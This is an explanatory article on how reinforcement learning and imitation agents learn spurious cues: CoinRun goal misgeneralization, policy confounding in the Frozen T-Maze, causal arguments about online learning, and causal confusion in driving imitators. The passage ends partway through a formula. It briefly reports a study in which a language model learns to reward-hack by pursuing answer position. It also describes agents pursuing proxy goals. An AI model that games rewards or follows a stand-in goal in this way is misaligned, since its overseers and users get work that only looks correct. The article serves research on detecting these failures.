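# Targeted exploration to expose spurious correlations learned by reinforcement learning agents

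## How an agent learns the wrong cue, and why ordinary training hides it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step, the agent receives information about the state of its environment, such as the pixels of a video-game screen, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy, which is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

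*Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), gives the usual formal statement of the reinforcement learning problem, the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return of an episode is the discounted sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Many environments come in numerous versions, called levels. For example, each layout of a maze is a level, and a game that generates its own maps has a practically endless supply of levels.

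A new agent has no information about which actions lead to reward, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Common methods are to pick a random action a small fraction of the time or to add a bonus for varied choices to the training objective. On-policy algorithms, such as the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO), update the policy only from experience the current policy has just gathered, then discard that experience. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from experience gathered by earlier versions of the policy or by other policies, and they typically sample it from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. This difference matters because training can only correct mistakes that show up in its data, and a replay buffer may still contain situations that the current policy no longer encounters.

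### Correlation, cause and intervention

A self-driving car trained on ordinary days sees heavy traffic in daylight and light traffic after dark, although brightness does not cause traffic. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Seeing is not Believing* to define a spurious correlation, in which two variables with no direct causal link vary together because a third variable, which the agent usually does not observe, affects both. Here the third variable is the sun together with people's daily activity. A policy that has learned this correlation may drive badly on the night of a special event, when traffic is heavy even though it is dark.

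Hidden common causes are one source of such correlations. The agent's own behaviour is another, since a policy that has settled into a routine visits few states and may encounter two things only together. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) named this effect policy confounding. In both cases, the agent's experience contains a statistical link that is not causal and can vanish when the behaviour or the environment changes. A shortcut is a way of acting that relies on such a link and succeeds only while the link holds. The underlying error is causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes a correlate of reward, or of the right action, for its cause.

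Observation alone often cannot separate a cause from a correlate, but an intervention can. Intervening means setting a variable to a chosen value and seeing what follows. Deng and colleagues explain the idea with sailors, fruit and scurvy. Let $Y$ be a sailor's health and $X$ his diet. The conditional probability $P(Y \mid X = \text{fruit})$ describes the sailors who happened to eat fruit. If those were mostly officers, who also slept in dry cabins and did lighter work, their good health would prove little about fruit. The interventional probability $P(Y \mid do(X = \text{fruit}))$, written with the do-operator, describes a crew in which every sailor has to eat fruit, whatever his rank. In the causal model behind the notation, each variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes. The intervention replaces the equation for diet with a constant and leaves the others unchanged.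 Rank then no longer influences who eats fruit, so any remaining link between fruit and health comes from the fruit.

A reinforcement learning agent constantly intervenes by choosing its own actions, so it can often learn what those actions do. It has no such control over most of the rest of its environment. If the object that earns the reward is always in the same place, the agent's experience contains no information about what would happen if someone moved it.

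### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration of the problem. It mainly uses Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games that generate their own levels. In one of these games, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, too many for memorizing particular maps to work, and became good at the game.

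Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at random reachable spots. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. They distinguish it from a capability failure, where an agent in an unfamiliar setting dies, gets stuck or does nothing sensible. The reward function was correct throughout. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor either, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

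The agent may have learned to go right, or it may have learned to go to the tall wall beside which the coin used to stand. To decide between these hypotheses, the experimenters built levels whose end wall the agent could walk through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and continued through it every time, which supports the first hypothesis. But PPO trains an actor, which chooses the actions, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to states just in front of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

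An agent's raw score can hide which cue it has learned. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment in a company paper that promotes their own method. The standard agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that only moved right, jumping or dropping at random, got the coin 55.50% of the time, because coins often lie on the way. Without that comparison, the trained agent's score could look like a partly learned interest in coins. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could easily come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Its behaviour in one level is consistent with this explanation, as it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

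As a remedy, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in some of the training levels. Changing just 2% of levels made the agents go for the coin far more often at test time, and changing more helped further. Later accounts tend to overstate this result. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write that 2% "prevents" the failure, but the original claim is that it "greatly improved" matters. When jbkjr and Langosco (2021) presented the results on the forum LessWrong, in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a commenter, adamShimi, read the chart as showing a drop in goal failures to about a third. He also noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the coin moved more often. He guessed, though nobody in the thread tested it, that the network had learned that running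 right was not enough before it became competent at anything better.

Varying the coin's position slightly during training can also work. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication by Rohin Shah and colleagues, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere at test time. Variation helped less in a maze game from the original study, where the agent, a mouse, had to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, long after the corner had stopped perfectly predicting where the cheese was.

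The same design also applies to language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a multiple-choice version in which the correct, rewarded answer in the biased training set is labeled A, and the model learns to pursue the answer's position.

### Why a high return proves so little

When every training level has the coin at the end, the return cannot be used to distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that just runs right. The return remains nearly useless for this even when the two agents would score differently on some of the levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal scores clearly below the best possible on the true goal. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle is distinguishing because a policy can reach the far end perfectly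 and still miss the coin.

Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing, and scale returns so that they run from 0 to 1. Any policy's average training return is then

$$V = \alpha\, V_{\text{dist}} + (1-\alpha)\, V_{\text{rest}}.$$

The shortcut matches the best possible policy on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels it scores at worst 0 where the best policy scores 1. Its total shortfall is therefore at most $\alpha$. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, a policy that ignores the intended goal altogether falls short by at most 1% of normalized return. Real training stops near the optimum. If it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can end with a policy that follows the stand-in goal everywhere.

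The fault would be even harder to detect in CoinRun. According to figures from Armstrong and colleagues, their trained agent missed about 41% of the moved coins, so if 1% of its training levels had contained moved coins, the misses would have lowered its return by roughly 0.4% of the maximum. Ordinary variation between training runs can easily hide a gap of that size. This argument depends on how returns are scaled. Where a single mistake loses far more reward than any success gains, the range of returns is wide, and 1% of it may be a large amount.

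This proves that a bad policy can pass, but not that training will produce one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested that separately in three small grid worlds, using domain randomization, the standard practice of drawing training levels at random from a fixed distribution. In one world, where the agent has to tell cheese from the dish it usually lies on, having about 1% distinguishing levels in training was enough for the agent to learn the intended goal. The other two, a maze with cheese in the corner and a game of keys and chests, needed about 10%. The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

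Research on classifiers met the same difficulty earlier and answered it by refusing to average. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), which builds on a framework of Sagawa and colleagues from 2019, sorts examples into groups by the correct answer and by the misleading attribute, and measures the error in each group. The gap between the error in the worst group and the average error,

$$\Delta_{\text{spurious}} = R_{\max} - R_{\text{avg}},$$

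shows how far the model leans on the attribute, even when the average looks excellent. But somebody has to name the attribute before anyone can form the groups.

### What it takes to expose a shortcut

A method for deliberately exposing a shortcut therefore needs some idea of what the shortcut might be, a way to reach states or levels where it fails, and a comparison that separates reliance on the shortcut from lack of skill. The CoinRun experimenters already had an idea of the shortcut because they had built the correlation into the game. Outside the laboratory, getting that idea is usually the hardest part.

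General principles help only modestly in predicting which cue an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt stand-in goals that are easier to detect than the real one, or that can be achieved more often along the way. Their keys-and-chests agent, an example of the second kind, was rewarded only for opening chests but trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, including many that could open nothing. The evidence conflicts on which visual features an agent will favour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on coloured shapes in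 mazes and found that shape usually outweighed colour. They also found that a preference for a feature learned in the first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal, and that swapping the order of the stages could change the outcome considerably. A tester who knows only the final training task may therefore look for the wrong shortcut.

Brown and Young offer a way to make the guess better informed. They model an agent's preferences with a few hidden variables that change during training, and use the training history to predict which of two objects the agent will choose in a maze it has never seen. The predictions were good, though the setting was very simple, with single objects that each had one colour and one shape. An automatic signal such as regret can also replace the explicit hypothesis about what the agent might be getting wrong. Regret is the gap between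 a policy's return in a level and the best possible return there, and an algorithm that can measure it can look for levels where it is large.

Putting an agent in the revealing situations is sometimes trivial, as when moving a coin takes a few lines of code, and sometimes impossible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the agent can train in distinguishing levels once they have been identified, and that the reward signal is reliable there. The second assumption is somewhat doubtful, because designers have checked their reward functions least in rare cases. If the reward in those levels is wrong, training on more of them will reinforce the wrong behavior.

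CoinRun again shows how to make the comparison. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and dead ends separately from runs in which the agent reached the end without the coin. As a baseline, they measured how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see. This baseline revealed that an agent trained only with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would. Perhaps the trained agent was not wholly indifferent to coins, or perhaps its route was lucky.

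They also tried to formalize the distinction between wrong goals and missing skills by comparing two probabilities for a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what a policy did in the test environment. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, assumes a goal-directed agent and averages over the reward functions it might be pursuing. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, assumes an unoptimized mechanism and averages over the fixed rules it might be following. When reward is low, the policy is classed as pursuing the wrong goal if $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is greater on average, and as lacking the necessary skill if $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is greater. On trajectories they constructed by hand in a 20-by-20 grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for one that wandered at random until it happened on a memorized path. They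 concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, which is why most experiments rely on baselines and on tests like the permeable wall.

### Who does the steering

An agent can expose a wrong cue itself if its training objective rewards actions that test what it has learned, or if it explores widely enough to reach unfamiliar states. The training procedure can also expose the cue through its choice of practice levels, or an outside tester can change something in a finished agent's environment and watch how it behaves. In the first two cases, the agent learns from the revealing experience, which may correct its policy. The tester only finds the fault, but can do so in an agent that someone else trained. Langosco and colleagues used both of the methods that come from outside the agent. They moved the coin to test finished agents, and they changed the training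 by moving it in 2% of the levels.

An agent normally explores because an untried action might bring more reward than the ones it has tried, and once its return stops rising, it has little reason to keep looking. A shortcut that works already earns nearly the maximum return, so exploring for more reward tends to leave the shortcut in place. In targeted exploration, the agent instead seeks out situations where two explanations of its past success predict different results, even though this may lower its return along the way.

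Exploration can't expose a spurious correlation that holds throughout the training environment. In the original CoinRun training levels, the coin was always at the end, so an agent could have explored all 100,000 levels completely without finding a coin anywhere else. Exposing the correlation required changing the levels. Exploration can help when the training environment contains states that break the correlation but the agent has stopped visiting them.

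## The Frozen T-Maze: pushing an agent off its usual path

Suau and colleagues built the Frozen T-Maze to demonstrate policy confounding, in which the agent itself creates the misleading cue by becoming good at the task. The agent starts at the left-hand end of the maze, where it sees a green or purple signal. It has to travel to the right-hand end and enter one of two goals. The goal whose colour matches the signal gives a reward of +1, and the other gives −1. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, so the best policy takes a shortest route. The agent can see its location at every step, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it. Its network therefore receives a stack of the ten most recent observations, which is long enough to include the signal throughout a direct trip.

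### How location comes to stand in for the signal

Early in training, the agent wanders and may reach any cell after either signal. Its location doesn't indicate which goal gives the reward, so it needs the signal to choose. Later it learns two efficient routes. After a green signal it moves up and follows the top of the maze to the green goal, and after a purple signal it moves down and follows the bottom. Once the agent keeps to these routes, it visits the upper cells only when the signal was green. Its position after the first move therefore indicates which signal it saw, and the network can ignore the signal from then on without losing any reward. The maze has other routes of the same length, and an agent whose routes shared some cells would still need the signal in those cells.

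Once location and signal always agree, remembering the signal no longer improves predictions on new data. Further training can then overwrite the part of the network that used the signal, even though forgetting it earns the agent no extra reward. An agent with a lookup table would not have this problem, because the table has a separate entry for each combination of location and signal.

Suau and colleagues call what the network retains a state representation, a function $\Phi$ that reduces the full state $s$, here the history of everything the agent has seen and done, to some of its variables. A representation is Markov if the retained variables are enough to predict the reward and the next retained variables in every state, and $\pi$-Markov if they are enough in the states that the policy $\pi$ visits. The smallest Markov representation of the maze is the signal and the current location,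 but under the best policy, location alone is $\pi$-Markov from the first move onwards.

A policy $\pi$ confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s_t), a_t) \neq R^{\pi}(do(\Phi(s_t)), a_t),$$

or if the corresponding inequality holds for the probabilities of the next represented state. The left-hand side is the reward in those states that share the retained values and that the policy actually visits. On the right, the do-operator sets the retained variables to the same values and considers every state that has them, whether or not the policy ever goes there.

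Suppose $\Phi$ retains only location and the agent is at the green goal. Under its own best policy, the agent gets there only after a green signal, so the reward is +1. If we instead place the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward is +1 after green and −1 after purple. With equally likely signals, the average would be 0, although the agent always received +1 there in its recent experience.

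Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a $\pi$-Markov representation has strictly fewer variables than a minimal Markov one, the policy has confounded it. A confounded representation can also include a variable irrelevant to the task. In their example, an agent walks to a goal while a clock counts its steps. If the agent always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, the step number determines its location, so a policy that depends only on the clock earns the full reward. They suggest that the same effect explains why game-playing agents in earlier reports used timers and background clouds as cues.

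### Why ice makes a fair test

To see whether this happens in practice, Suau and colleagues trained agents in the ordinary maze and periodically tested them in a version with a patch of ice in the middle. The ice makes an agent in the upper cell move down twice and an agent in the lower cell move up twice. An agent that saw green and took the top route therefore ends up on the bottom route, where a policy that relies on location heads for the purple goal.

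They test what they call out-of-trajectory generalization, the ability to cope with unfamiliar paths through a familiar environment. Out-of-distribution generalization is broader and also covers environments whose rewards, observations or dynamics have changed. In their example, an office robot fetches coffee through a corridor and collects copies from the printer room. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and brings back copies instead. The robot could always have taken that route, and the room has not changed, whereas a wet floor or a request for a glass of water would be new.

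The ice changes the dynamics, so whether the test is fair depends on where the agent ends up. The agent could have made the same two moves by itself in the original maze, and the signal and goals still work as before. An agent that remembered both the signal and its location would need no new knowledge to recover. Agents trained with a different algorithm support this, since they performed optimally in the icy maze even though they had never encountered ice either.

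In a second check, which did not use ice, Suau and colleagues gave the policy network the same stack of observations twice, once with the real signal and once with its colour swapped. They compared the action probabilities using the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Before training, the swap had almost no effect anywhere. After 10,000 steps it had a large effect in the top right cell, next to the goals, so the network had learned to use the signal in the right place. That effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the effect in the starting cell had grown.

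### A key, a door and a detour

Two other small environments produce the same habit in different ways. In one, Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key near the start of a corridor and then open a door at the far end. Its current observation does not show whether it has the key, so it has to remember where it has been. In training it always starts near the key, so a competent agent always has the key by the time it approaches the door. The test starts the agent in the second-to-last cell without the key. It should go back, but an agent that infers from its location that it has the key continues to the door.

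The Diversion environment requires no memory. The agent crosses a two-row grid and sees eight binary numbers, seven for its column and one for its row. The best route stays in the top row, so the network can ignore the eighth number. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row. Policy confounding can therefore occur without hidden information, because an agent can learn to ignore an input it can see if that input never changes along the usual route.

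### What keeps the signal in use

Suau and colleagues compared PPO, which is on-policy, with the deep Q-network (DQN), an off-policy algorithm that estimates the return of each action and trains on samples from a replay buffer. They averaged the results over 10 random seeds. In all three environments, PPO's return in the test version at first rose with its training return, then fell as the agent settled on one route. DQN remained optimal in both the training and test versions long after it had converged.

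DQN succeeded here because it kept old data. Its buffer held 100,000 experiences, and when Suau and colleagues cut it to 10,000, performance on the ice declined after the initial exploration. Buffer size also mattered in the other two environments. A standard buffer discards its oldest experience first. The agent began by acting entirely at random, and its exploration rate fell to zero over the first 20,000 steps, so from step 30,000 the small buffer contained no exploratory moves. The large buffer may never have discarded anything, since the runs seem to have lasted about 100,000 steps. In a much longer run, it too would presumably fill up with experiences from a settled policy. The experiment is therefore better evidence for keeping varied experience than for off-policy learning itself.

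Continued exploration could make up for a small buffer. With a buffer of 10,000 experiences and a final exploration rate of 0.1 instead of 0, DQN still handled the ice. PPO has no fixed exploration rate to adjust, so Suau and colleagues made the environment replace the agent's action with a random one 20% of the time. With this noise, PPO's performance no longer deteriorated on the ice. Random actions also helped in Diversion but were not enough in Key2Door.

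The layout of the corridor probably explains the exception. In the T-Maze, a few stray moves can put an agent that saw green on the purple route, so noise regularly breaks the link between location and signal. In Key2Door, stray moves do not take the key away from an agent that has it. To reach the far end without the key, the agent would have to miss it and then walk the length of the corridor, moving against its policy at nearly every step. Occasional noise rarely produces this, though a separate exploration phase at the start of each episode might.

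Adding more random actions is not always an option, because they may be dangerous outside a simulator and enough of them can change which policy is best. For instance, an agent that sometimes stumbles on a cliff path does better to walk further from the edge. Suau and colleagues present their mazes as teaching examples and leave open how much policy confounding matters in realistic tasks.

### Whether online learning is immune

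Schulte and Poupart (2025), in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, reach a conclusion that seems to rule all this out. They argue that an agent can treat the frequencies in its data as the effects of actions if it could execute the policy that generated the data, meaning that it observes everything that policy used. Agents that learn online, by interacting with the environment themselves, normally meet this condition. A 2024 preprint of the work was titled *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*. Lyle and co-authors, among others, disagree and claim that causal confusion does arise in online learning.

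Schulte and Poupart have a strong argument. Rewards come after actions and cannot cause them, so a link between an action and a later reward can mislead only if something else influenced both. A program's actions depend on the inputs that its interface provides, and in online learning the learner has those same inputs. If the program sometimes acts at random, the random draw affects the reward only through the action. No hidden common cause remains, and for observations $O$ and an action $a$

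$$P(R \mid O, A = a) = P(R \mid O, do(A = a)).$$

The same equality holds for the next state, and therefore for long-run returns, because these are built from rewards and transitions. A replay buffer doesn't change this, because the earlier policies had the same inputs as the current one.

An ice hockey example shows what happens when the condition fails. A player shoots only when he is healthy and close to the goal, and the shot succeeds only if the goalkeeper is unhealthy. Each person is healthy with probability 1/2. In a talk on the paper, Schulte and Poupart imagine a coach who watches another team, sees that half of its shots from close range go in, and orders his own players to shoot whenever they are close. They score a quarter of the time, and he wrongly concludes that they are worse players. Every shot he watched came from a healthy player, whereas half of his own team's shots come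 from unhealthy ones. A player who learns from his own games knows whether he is healthy. For a healthy player close to the goal, the observed success rate and the effect of deciding to shoot are both 1/2.

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar error in the video game Pong. An expert program aims the ball where its opponent is unlikely to reach it. A second program learns from recordings of the expert's games but cannot see the opponent's position, so it overestimates how effective shots to the centre are.

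This does not contradict the Frozen T-Maze, because the two analyses intervene on different things. Schulte and Poupart set the action and leave the agent's past as it was, whereas Suau and colleagues set the variables that the network retains, which in the maze means moving the agent. Once the agent has settled into its routine, it reaches the top right cell only after a green signal, and going on to the green goal always earns +1. Forcing it to enter the green goal from there would also earn +1, because the signal was still green, so the observed and interventional rewards agree, as the theorem requires. If the agent is in the same cell after a purple signal, the same action earns −1, but the settled policy never produces that situation, so its data can't be used to estimate that reward.

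The analyses also make different assumptions about memory. Schulte and Poupart's agent bases its decisions on its current observation and on a belief about whatever is hidden, which it updates from its whole history, so it never loses the signal. They allow the agent to leave out some variables as long as it keeps all the causes of its actions, but this condition does not prevent the failure in the maze. Once the network bases its later moves on location alone, location is the only cause of those moves, so the location-only representation meets the condition and still fails on the ice.

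Their criterion for an irrelevant variable runs into the same difficulty if an agent applies it to its own data. An agent can ignore a variable if the reward and next state are independent of it, given the action and the action's causes. The signal does not meet this criterion in a correct causal diagram of the maze, because it determines which goal gives the reward. But it does meet the criterion in a settled agent's data, because location already reveals the signal.

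Forgetting can create the kind of confounding that Schulte and Poupart warn about. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the learner has a shorter memory than the policy that generated its data. The first action is arbitrary, and the best second action is to repeat it. The recorded policy always repeats, so to a learner that cannot remember the first action, either choice at the second step seems to work every time. If the learner chose without that memory, it would match the first action only half the time. The forgotten action is a confounder because it influenced both the second action and its result. Schulte and Poupart's 2025 condition correctly excludes this case because such a learner could not execute the recorded policy, but the simpler claim that online learning is causal would not exclude it.

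A small experiment in *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that off-policy training does not guarantee safety either. The environment had two state variables, $X$ and $Z$, and $Z$ had no effect on the reward. Soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that learns by interacting with the environment, reached high rewards but relied on $Z$. It did worse when the experimenters held $Z$ at zero, and worse still after a larger change. A version that also learned a model of the environment failed catastrophically because it had built the false link into the model. These tests changed the environment itself, so the failure is broader than the one in the icy maze.

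An online agent can thus estimate the effects of its actions correctly in every state it visits and still choose badly once something moves it outside those states. Schulte and Poupart's theorem is consistent with this, since it does not guarantee that online training removes spurious correlations from policies. For future work, they suggest that an online agent could use its exploration to run experiments on the causal structure of its environment.

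### The advantage function as a partial remedy

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) finds that the advantage, a quantity many algorithms already compute, offers some protection. Policy-gradient algorithms, such as PPO, change the probability of each sampled action in proportion to a weight. The weight can be the action's value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Most algorithms instead use the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ makes individual updates less erratic without changing the average update.

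Suau shows that the subtraction does something more when the network has dropped a variable. $V$ then has to be an average over all the states that look the same to the network, weighted by how often the policy visits them. $Q$ can still reflect the true state, because it comes at least partly from the returns that followed. Under these assumptions,

$$A^\pi_\Phi(s,a) = \bigl(1 - P^\pi(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\bigr)\bigl(Q^\pi(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\bigr),$$

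where $\tilde{Q}$ is the average value of all other combinations of state and action that share the same representation. The more often a combination occurs, the smaller the first factor becomes, so routine successes count for less and rare events for more.

Suau calculates the effect for a Key2Door corridor with locations 0 to 6, in which the agent retains only its location. At the door, the agent receives a reward of +1 if it has the key and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the weights for moving right at location 6 under three policies that take the best action with different probabilities.

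| Probability of best action | Probability of having no key at location 6 | Value with key | Advantage with key | Value without key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.168 | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.000 | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

If the weights are raw values, each success at the door reinforces moving right with a weight of 1, while a failure has a weight of 0 and changes nothing. With advantages, a success barely reinforces the habit once it has become routine, but a failure pushes strongly against it. The two methods would give the same average update over infinitely many samples, but real batches are small and may include location 6 only in cases where the agent has the key.

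In the same three environments, again with 10 seeds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions. Those trained on raw values did poorly in the test versions. REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, gave similar results. Larger batches helped the agents trained on raw values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the original experiments. Suau attributes this to most implementations also normalizing the advantages in each batch, which involves dividing them by their standard deviation. If nearly all the advantages in a batch are tiny, this scales them up again. In Key2Door, PPO failed the test with normalization and passed without it, which supports this explanation. The original gap between PPO and DQN therefore partly reflects a default setting and is not a clean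 comparison of on-policy with off-policy learning.

The test of whether the agents used the signal was again to swap it in the network's input. After 100,000 steps in the Frozen T-Maze, the agent trained on advantages used the signal throughout the maze, while the one trained on raw values ignored it everywhere except at the start. But the first agent also still took a variety of equally short routes, whereas the second had settled on one route for each signal. Varied routes alone can keep location from revealing the signal, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came directly from the reweighting in the theorem.

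Suau notes that the theorem assumes discrete states and actions, and that it no longer holds in its present form if a network estimates $Q$ entirely from the same reduced representation. He and his colleagues had designed the three environments to expose policy confounding, and he draws no conclusions about more complex tasks. Reweighting also requires the agent to have the rare experiences it emphasizes. In the last row of the table, where the policy takes the best action 90% of the time, the probability of arriving at location 6 without the key rounds to zero, so a training run might never include that failure.

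## Testing rival causal explanations of an expert's behaviour

An imitation learning agent learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert performing a task, instead of learning from reward. It usually does this by behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed.

An agent that imitates an expert can copy the right action for the wrong reason. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described how this happens and made an early attempt to correct it with targeted interventions. They trained policies for many rival explanations of the expert's behaviour, then ran tests to find out which was right.

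### The brake light on the dashboard

Their illustration is a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard. An indicator on the dashboard lights up as soon as the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light is already on in most of the frames when the driver brakes, and the network can predict the driver's action accurately from the light alone. On the road, the network has to start braking by itself. The light is off, so it doesn't brake, and the light stays off. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked, has to base its braking on the pedestrian in front of the car instead, and it drives well.

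The first network did worse with more information because the extra information was an effect of the expert's earlier actions. In the recordings, the expert's previous action is an excellent predictor of its next one. Once the imitator takes over, the light reflects the imitator's actions instead, and the correlation no longer holds. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem, since the expert produced those too.

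An imitator has to work out what caused the expert's actions, but Schulte and Poupart's theorem concerns the effects of actions on reward. Their condition for learning from someone else's data therefore does not help here, even though the imitator observes everything the expert used.

De Haan and colleagues found signs of the same problem in earlier driving research. Wang and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and gave one of them the car's recent path as an extra input. That network predicted held-out recordings better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better), but it drove worse. It scored 144.92 against 268.95 for distance and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied so much between runs that they would be weak evidence alone, but the network also did worse on the other driving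 measures.

To study the effect under controlled conditions, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in five standard tasks. These were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The previous action added one input in MountainCar and three in Hopper, and appeared as a small digit on the screen in the Atari games. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. Every imitator reached nearly zero error on held-out recordings, but those given the previous action either needed far more demonstrations to perform well or never did. In Pong, the imitator given the digit predicted the expert's actions better than the one without it, but played worse.

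### Why the recordings cannot settle the question

Finding the true causes by analysing the recordings would take less effort. Standard algorithms for this, such as the PC algorithm, keep a feature as a possible cause of the action only if it still helps predict the action after the analyst has accounted for common causes, which here are the previous state and action.

In MountainCar, the two features that cause the expert's action shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with it, and the previous action shared 0.654 bits, so raw correlation couldn't identify the previous action as the false cause. After de Haan and colleagues accounted for the previous state and action, the figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, and the algorithm would have ruled out all three features as causes. The car's physics are deterministic, so its position and velocity add no information once the previous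 state and action are known. Many realistic tasks have at least some features that are predictable in this way, such as a goal that stays fixed throughout an episode.

An intervention avoids the difficulty because the expert would keep driving if someone switched on the brake light by hand. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that an imitator whose actions match the expert's under every such intervention must have identified the same causes as the expert.

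### One network for every explanation

In this method, an explanation of the expert's behaviour is a causal graph that lists only which features influence the action. Learning such a graph is a smaller task than learning a causal model of the environment. With $n$ features, each graph is a vector $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones, so there are $2^n$ possible graphs: 8 for MountainCar, 16,384 for Hopper with 14 features, and about a billion for an Atari screen reduced to 30 features.

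Training a separate network for each graph would be hopeless, so de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]).$$

The product $X \odot G$ sets every feature outside the chosen subset to zero. The network also receives $G$, so it can distinguish a feature whose value is zero from one that is switched off. In training, the graph $G$ is drawn uniformly at random, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining features. A single set of weights therefore contains a policy for every subset. The same kind of policy can also be used to audit an agent that someone else has trained.

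The recordings can't show which of these policies to use, because a policy that relies on the previous action may fit them best of all. De Haan and colleagues offer two ways to choose. In policy execution mode, the program runs the policies in the environment and compares their returns. It starts with a weight $w_i = 0$ for every feature and repeats four steps:

1. It draws a subset from the distribution
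$$p(G) = \prod_i \text{Bernoulli}\bigl(G_i \mid \sigma(w_i/\tau)\bigr) \propto \exp\bigl(\langle w, G\rangle/\tau\bigr),$$
where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much the choice varies.
2. It runs $\pi_G$ for one episode and records the return $R_G$.
3. It fits a linear regression, $R_G \approx \langle w, G\rangle + b$, to all the episodes so far.
4. It uses the new weights in the next draw.

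At the end, the program keeps the most probable subset, which contains the features with positive weights. The regression estimates only $n+1$ numbers, so the program can use it to rank subsets it has never run. The program uses reward at this stage, but only the total for each episode, and only to choose between policies it has already learned by copying.

Expert query mode asks the expert instead. The program first collects states by running policies with randomly chosen subsets. For each state, it measures how much the policies disagree:

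$$D(X) = \mathbb{E}_G\bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(\pi_G(X)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(X)\bigr)\bigr],$$

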